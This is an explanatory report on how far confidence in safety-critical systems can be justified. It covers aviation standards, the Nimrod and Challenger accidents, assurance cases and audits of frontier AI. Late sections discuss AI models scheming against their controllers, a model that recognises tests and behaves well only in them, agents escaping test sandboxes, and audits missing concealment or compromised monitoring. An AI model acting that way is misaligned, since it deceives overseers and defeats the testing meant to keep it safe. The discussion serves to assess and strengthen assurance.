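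Aircraft software has the best record. Holloway wrote in 2013 that no fatal commercial aircraft accident had been attributed to a software error, after about two decades in which most airliner software followed the previous edition of DO-178C. Terrain warning software had also nearly eliminated crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Holloway calls the evidence that the standard has succeeded "quite strong", but adds that nobody can reliably predict whether the success will continue unless they know the reasons for it.

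There are several possible reasons. Airliners also have backup systems, trained pilots and experienced manufacturers, and nearly all of them use the same standard, so there is no obvious group to compare them with. Bloomfield and Rushby credit prior confidence in the software. They add that someone who is 95 per cent sure it has no critical faults can use a failure-free period to predict another about ten times as long. Work done to meet DO-178C presumably contributes to that confidence, but nobody has derived the 95 per cent from a list of objectives.

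The aircraft record also doesn't show whether level A software has fewer faults than level C software. Comparing their accident rates wouldn't settle this, because level A software runs the most critical systems, such as flight controls, where a fault could kill everyone on board. A fairer study would compare how many faults are found after delivery in similar programs built to different levels. Such evidence is scarce, so the case for higher levels rests mainly on the reasonable idea that more thorough checking finds more faults.

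*On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014) is more pessimistic. It argues, from assessors' experience, that people have little hope of establishing at delivery whether a system is fit for safe use, and may find out only through an "unplanned experiment". However, better standards could make that experiment much cheaper. The paper's examples are hard to judge because confidentiality agreements kept them vague, and only one involved a product that was declared compliant and later proved unfit.

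### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In each accident, one faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly and the pilots lost control.

The main faults were in the requirements and assumptions, since MCAS did broadly what its designers had specified. They let it act on a single sensor, and Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract an unwanted activation. Partly for this reason, Boeing rated such an activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". Its simulator tests of pilots' responses didn't reproduce the sensor failure, which would have set off several other alarms at the same time.

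DO-178C isn't designed to catch mistakes like these. According to Holloway, it assumes that software that correctly meets its requirements won't make the aircraft unsafe. This holds only if a separate safety process has found the hazards and given the software the right requirements. In January 2018, nine months before the first crash, Holloway and Graydon published observations about whether the standard is adequate, and the first they listed was its reliance on that process and on the system requirements.

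More software objectives would probably have made little difference, because programmers would have checked the code more thoroughly against the same bad requirements. A builder can also start with too low a level if the hazard rating depends on an untested assumption. For the shutdown system, an analyst might choose level 1 when the plant needs level 3, because they wrongly assume that operators will always notice a missed shutdown and close the valves by hand.

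The 737 MAX crashes may not count against the record of aircraft software if a software error means only code that doesn't match its requirements. They do count under Rushby's definition of a fault-free system, which also covers requirements and assumptions, because MCAS had faults in both. His definition is more useful for passengers, because a faulty requirement or assumption can endanger them as much as faulty code.

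### When past experience is a poor guide

McGeorge and Glomsrud avoid safety integrity levels because they think technology and its uses now change too fast for past experience to show that the levels are still valid. A list of techniques that worked for simple control software may omit what matters most for a camera system that learns from examples, and may require work that no longer helps.

Johansson and Koopman (2022), in *Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering*, raise a broader concern about standards for cars. They see open questions, as carmakers automate more of the driving, about whether the required practices are effective, which ones engineers could drop and what engineers should add. They want engineers to trace each practice to its effect on safety, and to revise the practices using experience from an initially safe deployment. Warg, Skoglund and colleagues (2020),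 including Johansson, propose in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that automated driving should have numerical limits on risk instead of a few discrete levels. This would make the target more precise, but someone would still have to show that a car meets it.

Standards can prevent many accidents but may arrive late, as McGeorge and Glomsrud's account of steamboat history shows. Between 1816 and 1848, 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people. New laws made owners and captains responsible for the boilers, but explosions stayed common because neither group knew how to prevent them. Almost a century after the first explosion, engineers understood the causes, and standards based on that knowledge greatly reduced the number of accidents. Makers of a new technology may likewise have a duty to be careful but no proven precautions to follow.

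### Assessing the case directly

McGeorge and Glomsrud's alternative is to judge the argument and evidence for each system without first assigning the system a level. They used this approach for the self-navigating ferry.

They first found out what different stakeholders needed from the ferry, then wrote the guarantees and assumptions for its main parts as contracts. For example, the positioning system, which includes the thrusters, guarantees to move the ferry into a requested position, assuming it receives a request. The company deploying the ferry also has a contract, which guarantees that it will set a valid route and a safe distance from obstacles.

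Engineers can examine each contract by asking whether its guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions were true. They also examine the connections between contracts. For instance, the sensing system might correctly report every obstacle its designers had in mind, while the route planner needs data about every obstacle, including a swimmer nobody had considered. Applied to the 737 MAX, this method should have turned "pilots will quickly counteract an unwanted activation" into a claim that needed its own evidence.

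Assessors then ask whether the support for each guarantee is objective, relevant and sufficient. If they accept the case, they also accept the rigour of the work behind it; otherwise, the team has to do more work.

This lets a team spend its effort where it knows least. McGeorge and Glomsrud thought the autonomous navigation was the most uncertain part of the ferry, so they concentrated on it. They didn't re-examine the inside of the positioning system, which was complex but had already been assured and had a proven track record. So they relied on past experience, but only for a mature technology.

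The ferry project shows that engineers can organise an assessment this way, but not that the result is safer than it would be under a level-based scheme or that other assessors would have reached the same verdict. The approach also doesn't specify how much support is enough, so a builder can't know in advance how much work the assessors will require. A hurried or compliant panel could accept a weak case.

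### Why fix the level at all?

Fixed levels make assurance much easier to budget for and enforce. A builder can estimate the cost of a level 3 system before designing it, and a buyer can ask three suppliers to bid for the same work. A regulator can also point to an objective that the builder has missed, without having to prove that the omission is dangerous. This power matters most when a project is late and its managers are looking for checks to skip.

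*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) compares a Google DeepMind safety case with practice in established safety-critical industries. The case concerns whether an AI model is capable of scheming, which means secretly working against the people who control it. The review points out that without a rating of how much harm a failure could do, nothing formally determines how rigorous the case should be. Reviewers can still call the evidence thin, but the developer can reply that nobody had agreed on a higher standard.

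However, fixed levels still leave some room for negotiation. A builder can't negotiate the objectives for level A but can argue that the system belongs in level C, which would remove eight or nine objectives and most of the independent checks. The hazard rating therefore needs at least as much independent scrutiny as the code.

Fixed levels and direct assessment work better together. A level can set the minimum amount of work, so that a builder under pressure can't talk the assessors into accepting less. Direct assessment can then show whether that work justifies enough confidence in the system, and whether the level was right. Assessors may find little to add to the standard's list for a conventional shutdown system, but they should expect to add a lot for a ferry that navigates by itself.

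### Assurance levels for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels for independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The levels describe how confident an auditor is in her conclusions, so she could give a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length of audit | Estimated cost | What the auditor can examine | What she could still miss |
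|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | The system's responses and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2: Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Some of the system's internals, company records, staff interviews | Undisclosed systems, sophisticated fraud |
| 3: High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | All models and company activities, with continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring or hardware |
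| 4: Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Everything, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. At level 1, an auditor might report that she tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. She would take most of what the company told her at face value, and her report would resemble an accountant's limited assurance. At level 2, she would repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether it followed its release procedure.

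These levels address confidence more directly than the older schemes, and the list of what each level could miss is especially useful. But they still prescribe access, time and methods, so an auditor could spend months on a level 2 audit and still interview the wrong people. Nobody yet has a record of how often audits at different levels reached the right conclusions. Several of the people who proposed the levels also work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, which could benefit if audits became common.

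Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. These recommendations reflect what auditors can do as well as what the stakes require. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if significant investment began soon.

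They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, since a company may change its system within days of the audit. The right level depends on what the reader is worried about. An investor who mainly fears careless mistakes could get useful reassurance from level 2. A government that suspects a company of secretly training a dangerous model would need at least level 3.

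## What do accidents and studies show about misplaced confidence?

Assurance work can leave people confident in a system that is about to fail. Official inquiries described how this happened before the losses of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod in 2006. In both cases, people had information that should have lowered their confidence, but it didn't change the decision. Studies of risk analysts and safety engineers also give reasons to doubt confidence in ordinary projects. Researchers know much more about how misplaced confidence arises than about how to prevent it.

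### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review*, and later summarised its lessons for nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He explains that fuel had probably reached a hot-air pipe, at about 400 degrees, in a compartment in the lower fuselage. The crew couldn't get to the compartment, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

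The aircraft's recent safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The resulting documents presented the aircraft as safe.

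BAE's engineers had listed the fire hazard around the hot pipe as H73 but hadn't properly assessed it. The inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, states that BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". H73 was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it still had to deal with.

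The ministry's team then graded H73 "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that it had rated an explosion in that compartment "improbable" and that a higher rating would have led to further action. The team hadn't read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. Endorsement by three organisations therefore added little support for the safety case, because two of them had barely checked the first one's work.

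The Nimrod's 30 years of successful flying were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Almost everyone involved assumed from that record that the aircraft was "safe anyway", but many of the flights took place when it had a different design or a lighter workload. The manufacturers added more hot-air equipment in about 1979 and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989, and the RAF had used the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s.

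The record also contained warnings. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. But nobody was monitoring trends in fuel leaks or analysing past duct failures, according to a chapter of the inquiry's report reproduced by UKMAMS OBA, an RAF veterans' group.

The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. Although hindsight can make a danger seem more obvious than it was, this conclusion is plausible because the hazard was already on BAE's list and someone only had to finish assessing it.

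Britain introduced safety cases partly to avoid this kind of failure. As Graydon and Holloway recount, a government committee in the 1970s found that detailed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking. Safety cases were supposed to make organisations examine their own risks. Yet the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case came to treat it as another box-ticking exercise, and few of the engineers and crew at the aircraft's home base knew it existed.

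### Challenger and the cold seals

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. Hot gas had escaped from one of its booster rockets through a joint that two rubber rings were supposed to seal. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers investigated the accident and published its report that year.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

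The 24 flights before the accident couldn't settle the disagreement:

| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

The successful flights were only 1.27 times as likely if the managers' figure was right as if the engineers' was, so they were very weak evidence for the managers' figure. When the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about one in 68.

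Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, already had evidence that cold affected the seals. In flight, the joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. In 1985 the engineers squeezed the rubber rings, released them slightly and measured how quickly they sprang back. At 38 °C the rings never lost contact with the surface they were sealing. At 24 °C they took 2.4 seconds to regain contact, and at 10 °C they still hadn't regained it after ten minutes.

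On the evening before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 12 °C, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after a private discussion. The commission concluded that they did so against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The air temperature at launch was about 2 °C.

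The managers had also compared the temperatures of only those flights on which heat had damaged the seals. They saw no clear pattern because some damage had occurred in warm weather. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 19 °C or warmer, and on all four at 17 °C or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The managers' mistake resembles the Air Force's in the wartime armour example, since both overlooked missing cases that were needed to reach the right conclusion.

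The engineers had no flight data near freezing and couldn't say how much more likely the cold made a failure. These gaps in their case were a reason to be less confident in the seals, but the managers treated them as a reason to launch.

### Seven teams, one ammonia plant

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen et al., 2002) describes ASSURANCE, a European project that tested ordinary risk analysis by having seven teams each analyse the risks of the same ammonia storage facility. Risø National Laboratory in Denmark and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre then compared the results and looked for the causes of any differences.

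The teams differed widely about how often accidents would happen and how serious the consequences would be. To find out why, the coordinators divided the analyses into small steps, gave the teams specific cases to work through, and traced the differences to the teams' assumptions, data and calculation methods.

Teams that used probabilities ranked the accident scenarios similarly in importance, even when their frequency estimates differed greatly. But teams that judged scenarios by their consequences alone could produce a completely different ranking. A plant manager could therefore use a probabilistic analysis with some confidence to decide which hazard to tackle first, but should be much more cautious about using it to show that the total risk is below a legal limit.

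Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, write that independent analysts' risk assessments can differ by orders of magnitude. They think the most serious problems are finding all the hazards, deciding how accidents might unfold and estimating failure rates. Companies hold data on failures but often don't share it because they fear publicity and legal action.

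A single team usually can't see this spread in its own work. Suppose different teams' estimates of an accident's frequency are scattered around the true value, typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and one team says it is 95 per cent sure the true value is within a factor of three of its estimate. If the errors are log-normally distributed, a range that narrow would contain the true value only about 37 per cent of the time. To be right 95 per cent of the time, the team would have to allow for a factor of about 90.

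The team's interval may accurately reflect the uncertainty in the failure rates in its model, but it leaves out the possibility that another competent team would have chosen a different model or included another way for the tank to leak. Pasman and Rogers report that analysts still rarely give any range.

The benchmark teams' estimates of the same quantity differed so widely that most must have been wrong, including some from teams that were sure of their work. The benchmark couldn't show which team was right, because serious accidents at one plant are too rare for anyone to measure their true frequency. Close agreement wouldn't have proved the teams correct either, since they might all have used the same poor data.

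### Safety work that changes nobody's beliefs

Rae, McDermid, Alexander and Nicholson (2014) use the term "probative blindness" for a related problem, in which organisations carry out safety activities that provide assurance without giving anyone a good reason to revise their beliefs about safety. The paper identifies examples in past accidents and argues that the same thing happens in everyday safety work.

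The people involved in the Nimrod safety case believed at the start that the aircraft was safe. They still believed it after almost four years of work, even though most of the analysis of hazard H73 was missing. In the Challenger case, by contrast, the work on the seals did change the engineers' beliefs, but it didn't change the decision to launch because the managers who had the final say discounted it.

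An assurance activity is blind when no result would have made the engineers stop and investigate, either because the activity couldn't reveal a problem or because people would have explained the problem away. A successful test that barely changes anyone's beliefs isn't necessarily blind, because a failure might have made the engineers stop and investigate.

Haddon-Cave describes several habits that make misplaced confidence more likely. Consultants who had never seen a type of aircraft wrote long safety cases about it, partly to justify their invoices. Some firms had secretaries prepare safety cases from a standard format. Many safety cases were written to show that a system was safe, when their writers should have been asking what could make it unsafe.

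Impressive presentation can add to misplaced confidence. Haddon-Cave has seen argument diagrams several yards long, and warns that people can find false comfort in complexity. Graydon and Holloway are similarly concerned that decision-makers may trust a calculated confidence figure just because it looks rigorous. Complex diagrams and calculated figures can both produce the unearned feeling of confidence that Haugen describes.

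### What practitioners say about judging confidence

*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) is the most detailed study of how safety engineers judge assurance cases. Diemert interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases in industries such as cars, aviation, defence and rail. They averaged 16 years' experience in assurance.

All 19 participants used some form of peer review, 12 had used defeaters, and nine worked from checklists. Only five described checking step by step whether each conclusion in an argument followed from its premises. One participant said their organisation relied on peer review more than they were comfortable with.

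At most two participants had used a numerical method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of such methods. One said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Others worried that two people would enter different values or that a regulator wouldn't know how to interpret a figure such as 86 per cent.

Diemert also asked how people used their judgements of confidence. Fourteen participants used them to communicate with others, such as an organisation's decision-makers, but only six said they used them to support a decision about deployment. Many assessments might therefore have little influence on whether a system enters service, although the questions were open-ended and some participants may not have mentioned this use.

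Five earlier studies asked practitioners about assurance cases more broadly. Diemert summarises them as follows, and his own results are in the last row:

| Study | Participants | Main finding on assurance cases |
|---|---|---|
| Törner and Öhman | 10 interviewed | Useful for communication, but extra work |
| Nair and colleagues | 52 surveyed | Judging confidence is important but difficult |
| Doss and Kelly | 31 surveyed | 90% think regular re-evaluation is important |
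| Cheng and colleagues | 9 interviewed | Uncertainty and confidence are hard to manage |
| Almendra and colleagues | 31 surveyed | Regulation is the main reason for writing them |
| Diemert | 19 interviewed | Everyone uses review, and most distrust numerical methods |

These studies are useful evidence of what people do and what they find difficult. They don't show whether anyone's confidence was justified, because the researchers didn't compare participants' judgements with how safe the systems turned out to be. When Diemert asked about the effect of confidence assessment on real projects, 17 of the 19 participants said it had been positive. But 16 of them had worked as reviewers and 14 had written cases, so most were rating their own kind of work. He also recruited them through his professional network, so they may not be typical.

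No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether people judge a system's safety more accurately with an assurance case than without one. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by taking 20 small systems, planting serious faults in half of them, and giving engineers the same evidence about each. Some engineers, chosen at random, would also receive an assurance case. If those engineers became more confident about the faulty systems as well as the sound ones, the assurance cases would be raising their confidence without helping them tell the two apart.

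### Do the remedies work?

Independent review is the usual remedy for developers' overconfidence in their own work, but independence isn't enough unless the reviewer also examines the system itself. In the Nimrod case, QinetiQ was a separate company, yet it approved reports it hadn't read. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to follow paper trails rather than check what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

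A careful outsider will probably find some mistakes that the writers of an assurance case missed. But the practitioner studies don't measure how many serious flaws reviewers find, or how often they approve a bad case. A regulator could measure both by occasionally inserting a known error into a case before sending it for review.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their safety cases in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Crews at the Nimrod's base could have described how the aircraft was really being used. But the ministry's own team graded H73 "tolerable", so moving the work in-house wouldn't have been enough without people who had the time and skill to challenge it.

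A deliberate search for defeaters is meant to counter the assumption that a system is safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" for the same reason. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

The most direct evidence comes from one of Diemert's participants, who said their organisation found about 25 problems it hadn't seen before when it first searched for defeaters. That is encouraging, but it is one person's recollection with no comparison group, and another ordinary review might have found some of the same problems. Participants also said they didn't know when to stop searching.

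Bad news is harder to explain away when people have said in advance which result would change their decision. Suppose NASA and Thiokol had agreed, months before the Challenger disaster, not to launch below the lowest temperature at which the seals had worked. The managers could still have broken that rule, but they would have had to justify doing so, instead of asking the engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe.

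The best evidence for this remedy comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large American trials of treatments for cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other changes could have contributed, but the difference suggests that researchers had previously been free to choose favourable outcomes. There appears to be no comparable study of safety decisions.

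Commercial and financial pressure affected managers before both accidents. Thiokol's managers didn't want to disappoint a major customer. The part of the ministry that looked after the Nimrod had to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years, and the inquiry found that this distracted managers from safety. Companies paid to write or check a safety case face similar pressure, because they know which conclusion their customer would prefer.

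This remedy has the strongest experimental support, though the experiment concerned pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes work with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

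The researchers made several changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the new payment method. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about a safety argument. Still, the results give regulators a good reason to choose and pay safety assessors themselves, and to have someone repeat a sample of the assessors' work.

### The cases nobody investigates

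The public record of assurance is skewed toward failures because inquiries follow accidents. Investigators examined the Nimrod, Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX because people had died. When a safety case leads engineers to fix a dangerous fault before it causes an accident, there is usually no public report.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 safety cases are poor, and that systems with a poor case have a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident, while those with a sound case have a 0.1 per cent chance. On average there will be about 11 accidents, and inquiries will find a poor safety case behind 10 of them. Someone who read only the inquiry reports might conclude that about 90 per cent of safety cases are poor, when the true figure is 10 per cent. The reports would leave out 90 of the 100 poor cases, because those systems haven't had a serious accident yet.

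The problems with the Nimrod safety case were probably not unique, because Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases in general and Lord Cullen heard similar complaints about the railways. But neither inquiry shows how common such problems are. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, although he does not say how many accidents they have prevented.

Regulators could get a better estimate by examining a random sample of safety cases for systems that have had no accident. They would need to test the main claims against the equipment and talk to the people who operate it, since the Nimrod's safety case might have passed a check of the paperwork alone.

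## How far can confidence in AI systems be justified?

Engineers can justify fairly high confidence in an AI system that does a narrow job in well-understood conditions, especially if a conventional safeguard can stop it. They have much weaker grounds for confidence in a system that does open-ended work in changing conditions, because testing removes only some of their doubts. Existing assurance methods can show where the remaining doubts lie, but there is little sign that they can yet justify the confidence needed when a mistake could be catastrophic.

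### Why knowledge about AI systems is weaker

Programmers write the rule that closes the plant's feed valves, so a reviewer can read it. In machine learning, developers collect examples, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the examples. Suppose the chemical plant buys a driverless forklift truck whose camera software has to stop the truck when a person is in the way. Nobody has written a rule for what a person looks like, so a reviewer has none to check.

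Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, trace the resulting doubts to the task and its environment, the data, and the model. They define "assurance uncertainty" as a lack of knowledge about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. It can concern the evidence, the reasoning, the choice of main claim, or whether the argument will hold over time.

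The difficulty often starts with the specification. Engineers can state a pressure limit exactly, but they cannot list every pattern of brightness and colour values in a camera image that shows a person, who might be crouching, carrying a large box or half hidden by a pallet. Burton and Herd describe this as a semantic gap, meaning that what people intend a system to do is more varied than what they have specified. The gap widens when a machine takes over a decision from a person, such as a driver, who uses knowledge of the situation that nobody thought to write down.

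Engineers also have to turn a goal such as "avoid collisions" into things they can measure, like the share of people the software detects or how well it works on noisy images. The software could score well on every measure and still miss people for a reason the measures don't capture.

The data can mislead too. People usually label the training images by hand, and their mistakes may affect some kinds of image more than others. Computer-generated images avoid most labelling errors, but they may not look enough like the real plant. If the training and test images share these flaws, the software can learn the wrong thing and still pass its tests.

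Even with good data, a model may react unpredictably to something new or treat two nearly identical images differently. Its confidence figures may also be unreliable, so an output of "no person, 99 per cent" isn't necessarily right in 99 of every 100 such cases.

A system can be hazardous without a programming error or a broken part. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise from the limits of a system working as built. Conditions in the surroundings, such as low sun shining into a forklift's camera, expose these limits. Reviewers could examine every line of the forklift's code without finding them.

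### Which doubts can more testing reduce?

Burton and Herd express the safety claim as a contract. For every input that meets certain assumptions, the model's output must meet certain guarantees. Since a realistic model will always make some errors, engineers claim instead that it breaks the contract rarely enough:

P(guarantee fails, given that the assumptions hold) ≤ acceptable limit

This probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Engineers don't know those frequencies exactly, so they estimate the failure rate from a sample. Burton and Herd call the possible difference between the estimated rate and the real one the "assurance gap".

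Suppose the forklift's software misses one person in 1,000 in ordinary conditions, but one in ten when the person is crouching. Crouching people make up 0.1 per cent of the test images and 2 per cent of the people the truck meets:

estimated failure rate = (0.999 × 0.001) + (0.001 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0011

actual failure rate = (0.98 × 0.001) + (0.02 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0030

The truck fails to detect people almost three times as often as the test results indicate. If the engineers add a million test images with the same mix, they will become more certain of an incorrect failure rate.

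To separate the doubts that testing can reduce from those it can't, Burton and Herd use four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. Applied to the forklift, they look like this:

| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Does more testing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the world | Will someone step in front of the truck today? | No |
| Limited statistical precision | Is the miss rate on images like these 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 500? | Yes, even with more of the same tests |
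| Incomplete or unsuitable evidence | Do the test images represent this plant? | Only with different tests or observations from the plant |
| Poor knowledge of how things work | Have the engineers missed a whole class of situations? | Only if a test happens to reveal one |

Statistical confidence deals with the second row. The assurance gap depends especially on the last two rows, where engineers have to rely more on judgement. A developer who reports a very narrow confidence interval may therefore have resolved the least important source of doubt.

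For a given image, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that no sufficiently small change will alter the model's answer. Such a proof covers far more cases than a single test, but only cases close to that image. Someone still has to show that the chosen images represent conditions at the plant. The proofs also become harder to produce as models grow.

Another safeguard is a detector that stops the truck when an image looks unfamiliar. To build one, engineers have to define "familiar", which brings back the problem of specifying the surroundings. Truly unfamiliar images are also rare, so it is hard to measure how many the detector catches.

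Changing an AI system's task may be more effective than testing the system further. For example, a plant that uses a self-driving truck could require it to stop for any obstacle, so the software would no longer need to recognise people. The plant could also keep the truck on a well-lit, fenced route. Burton and Herd suggest starting with such restrictions, observing the system in use, and relaxing the restrictions as knowledge improves. If the observations contradict an assumption, the operator should tighten the restrictions or take the system out of service.

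Updates complicate this plan because retraining a model to recognise crouching people could make it worse at recognising running people. Burton and Herd want evidence that improving one property hasn't unacceptably weakened another. New surroundings can also weaken the old evidence, as happened with Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones.

Burton and Herd think a convincing argument that risk is acceptably low may be possible when the task and surroundings are uncertain but engineers understand the system well. It may also be possible when the system is hard to interpret but does a simple, well-defined job. When the task, surroundings and system are all highly uncertain, they consider such an argument "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies".

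That verdict dates from 2023 and comes from reasoning about how arguments fail, not from an experiment. Burton and Herd acknowledge that researchers need better ways to measure how complex a task is, so the boundary between possible and impossible cases is vague. In earlier work, though, Burton and others built what they considered a convincing case for a simple learned function that helps control a car's chassis. They could establish the relevant properties of the model and its surroundings with high certainty.

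### When a model might recognise the test

A general-purpose language model falls in the most difficult category. Its users can ask for almost anything, nobody has a complete specification of a good answer, and developers can't read its reasoning directly from its weights, the numbers set during training. The model might also behave differently if it detects a test. The forklift's camera software can perform badly on new images, but its makers have little reason to worry that it behaves well only because it has detected a test.

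This possibility limits what repeated testing can show. Suppose assessors start with 90 per cent confidence that a model is safe. They give 9 per cent to its being unsafe in a way that tests could reveal, and 1 per cent to its being unsafe but recognising tests and behaving well in them. Each successful test makes the 9 per cent possibility less likely. But a model that always recognises the test passes as often as a safe one, so even an endless run of successes can't raise confidence above:

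0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01) ≈ 0.989

If accepting an unsafe model would be 9,999 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the assessors need 99.99 per cent confidence that the model is safe. To get there from 98.9 per cent, they would need evidence that is about 111 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe and recognises tests. They could look for it by studying the model's internal workings, monitoring it in use, or designing tests that it can't tell apart from ordinary work. Each method would need its own argument. For example, assessors using such tests would have to show that the model can't tell the difference.

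Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating computers, depend on the further assumption that the agent can't reach real systems from the test environment. If this is false, the test can do harm, and a log of good behaviour inside the environment may leave out what the agent did elsewhere. The claim that the environment is isolated is a side claim and, like any other, needs its own evidence.

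### What DNV asks for

DNV has adapted assurance methods from shipping, energy and other industries to AI. In September 2023 it published a recommended practice, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671). According to its official scope, the document explains how to strengthen knowledge of a system's properties and behaviour, and so raise confidence that the system meets expectations. It also covers how to set requirements for a particular system and show that the system complies with them throughout its life.

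Assessors first find out who the system affects and what matters to them. They then build a structured argument and put most effort where gaps in knowledge could harm those people's interests. *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, Operations Engineer's summary of the practice for engineers, reports that the practice also gives guidance on modelling uncertainty numerically and judging the strength of knowledge.

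DNV wants assessors to examine the whole system, because a component's accuracy alone is a poor measure of risk. A camera that only warns a forklift driver has much less authority than one that controls the brakes, but less authority isn't always safer, since software may react faster than a person. DNV's practice also lets different companies assure their own parts and connect them through stated guarantees, much as McGeorge and Glomsrud did for the self-navigating ferry.

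A DNV certificate normally lasts three to five years. DNV (2023) argued that an AI system's certificate could become invalid with each new data point, so assurance should be continuous, or at least as frequent as the system's changes. This argument applies to a system that keeps learning in use. A model with fixed weights doesn't change when it collects data, although its users and surroundings may. For such a model, a sensible plan would be to reassess it at each update and monitor whether the original assumptions still hold.

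The practice doesn't cover the management systems or work processes of the organisations involved, so its users need another way to assess them. Even a sound method wouldn't have prevented the failure of the Nimrod safety case, because people approved reports without reading them.

DNV followed this with a position paper in March 2026. Announcing it, DNV (2026) set out four foundations for trustworthy AI in industry:

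- a model of the entire system, including people, equipment and surroundings
- a risk model that divides the system into manageable parts and accounts for uncertainty
- structured arguments that link claims to evidence and assumptions
- assurance that continues as the system and its surroundings change

Christian Agrell, who directs DNV's AI assurance programme, said that trustworthy AI "does not require us to start from zero". In summarising its paper *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, DNV adds that assurance methods need to work alongside MLOps, the routines engineers use to deploy, monitor and update learned models. An assessor can't keep a safety argument current unless someone tells her when the model changes.

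These principles are sensible, but some describe how to handle a problem without solving it. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025), a presentation on the practice, matches each difficulty with a response. For gaps in knowledge, the response is an approach based on risk and uncertainty. This approach should stop people from ignoring a gap, but someone still has to find the missing knowledge or decide to do without it.

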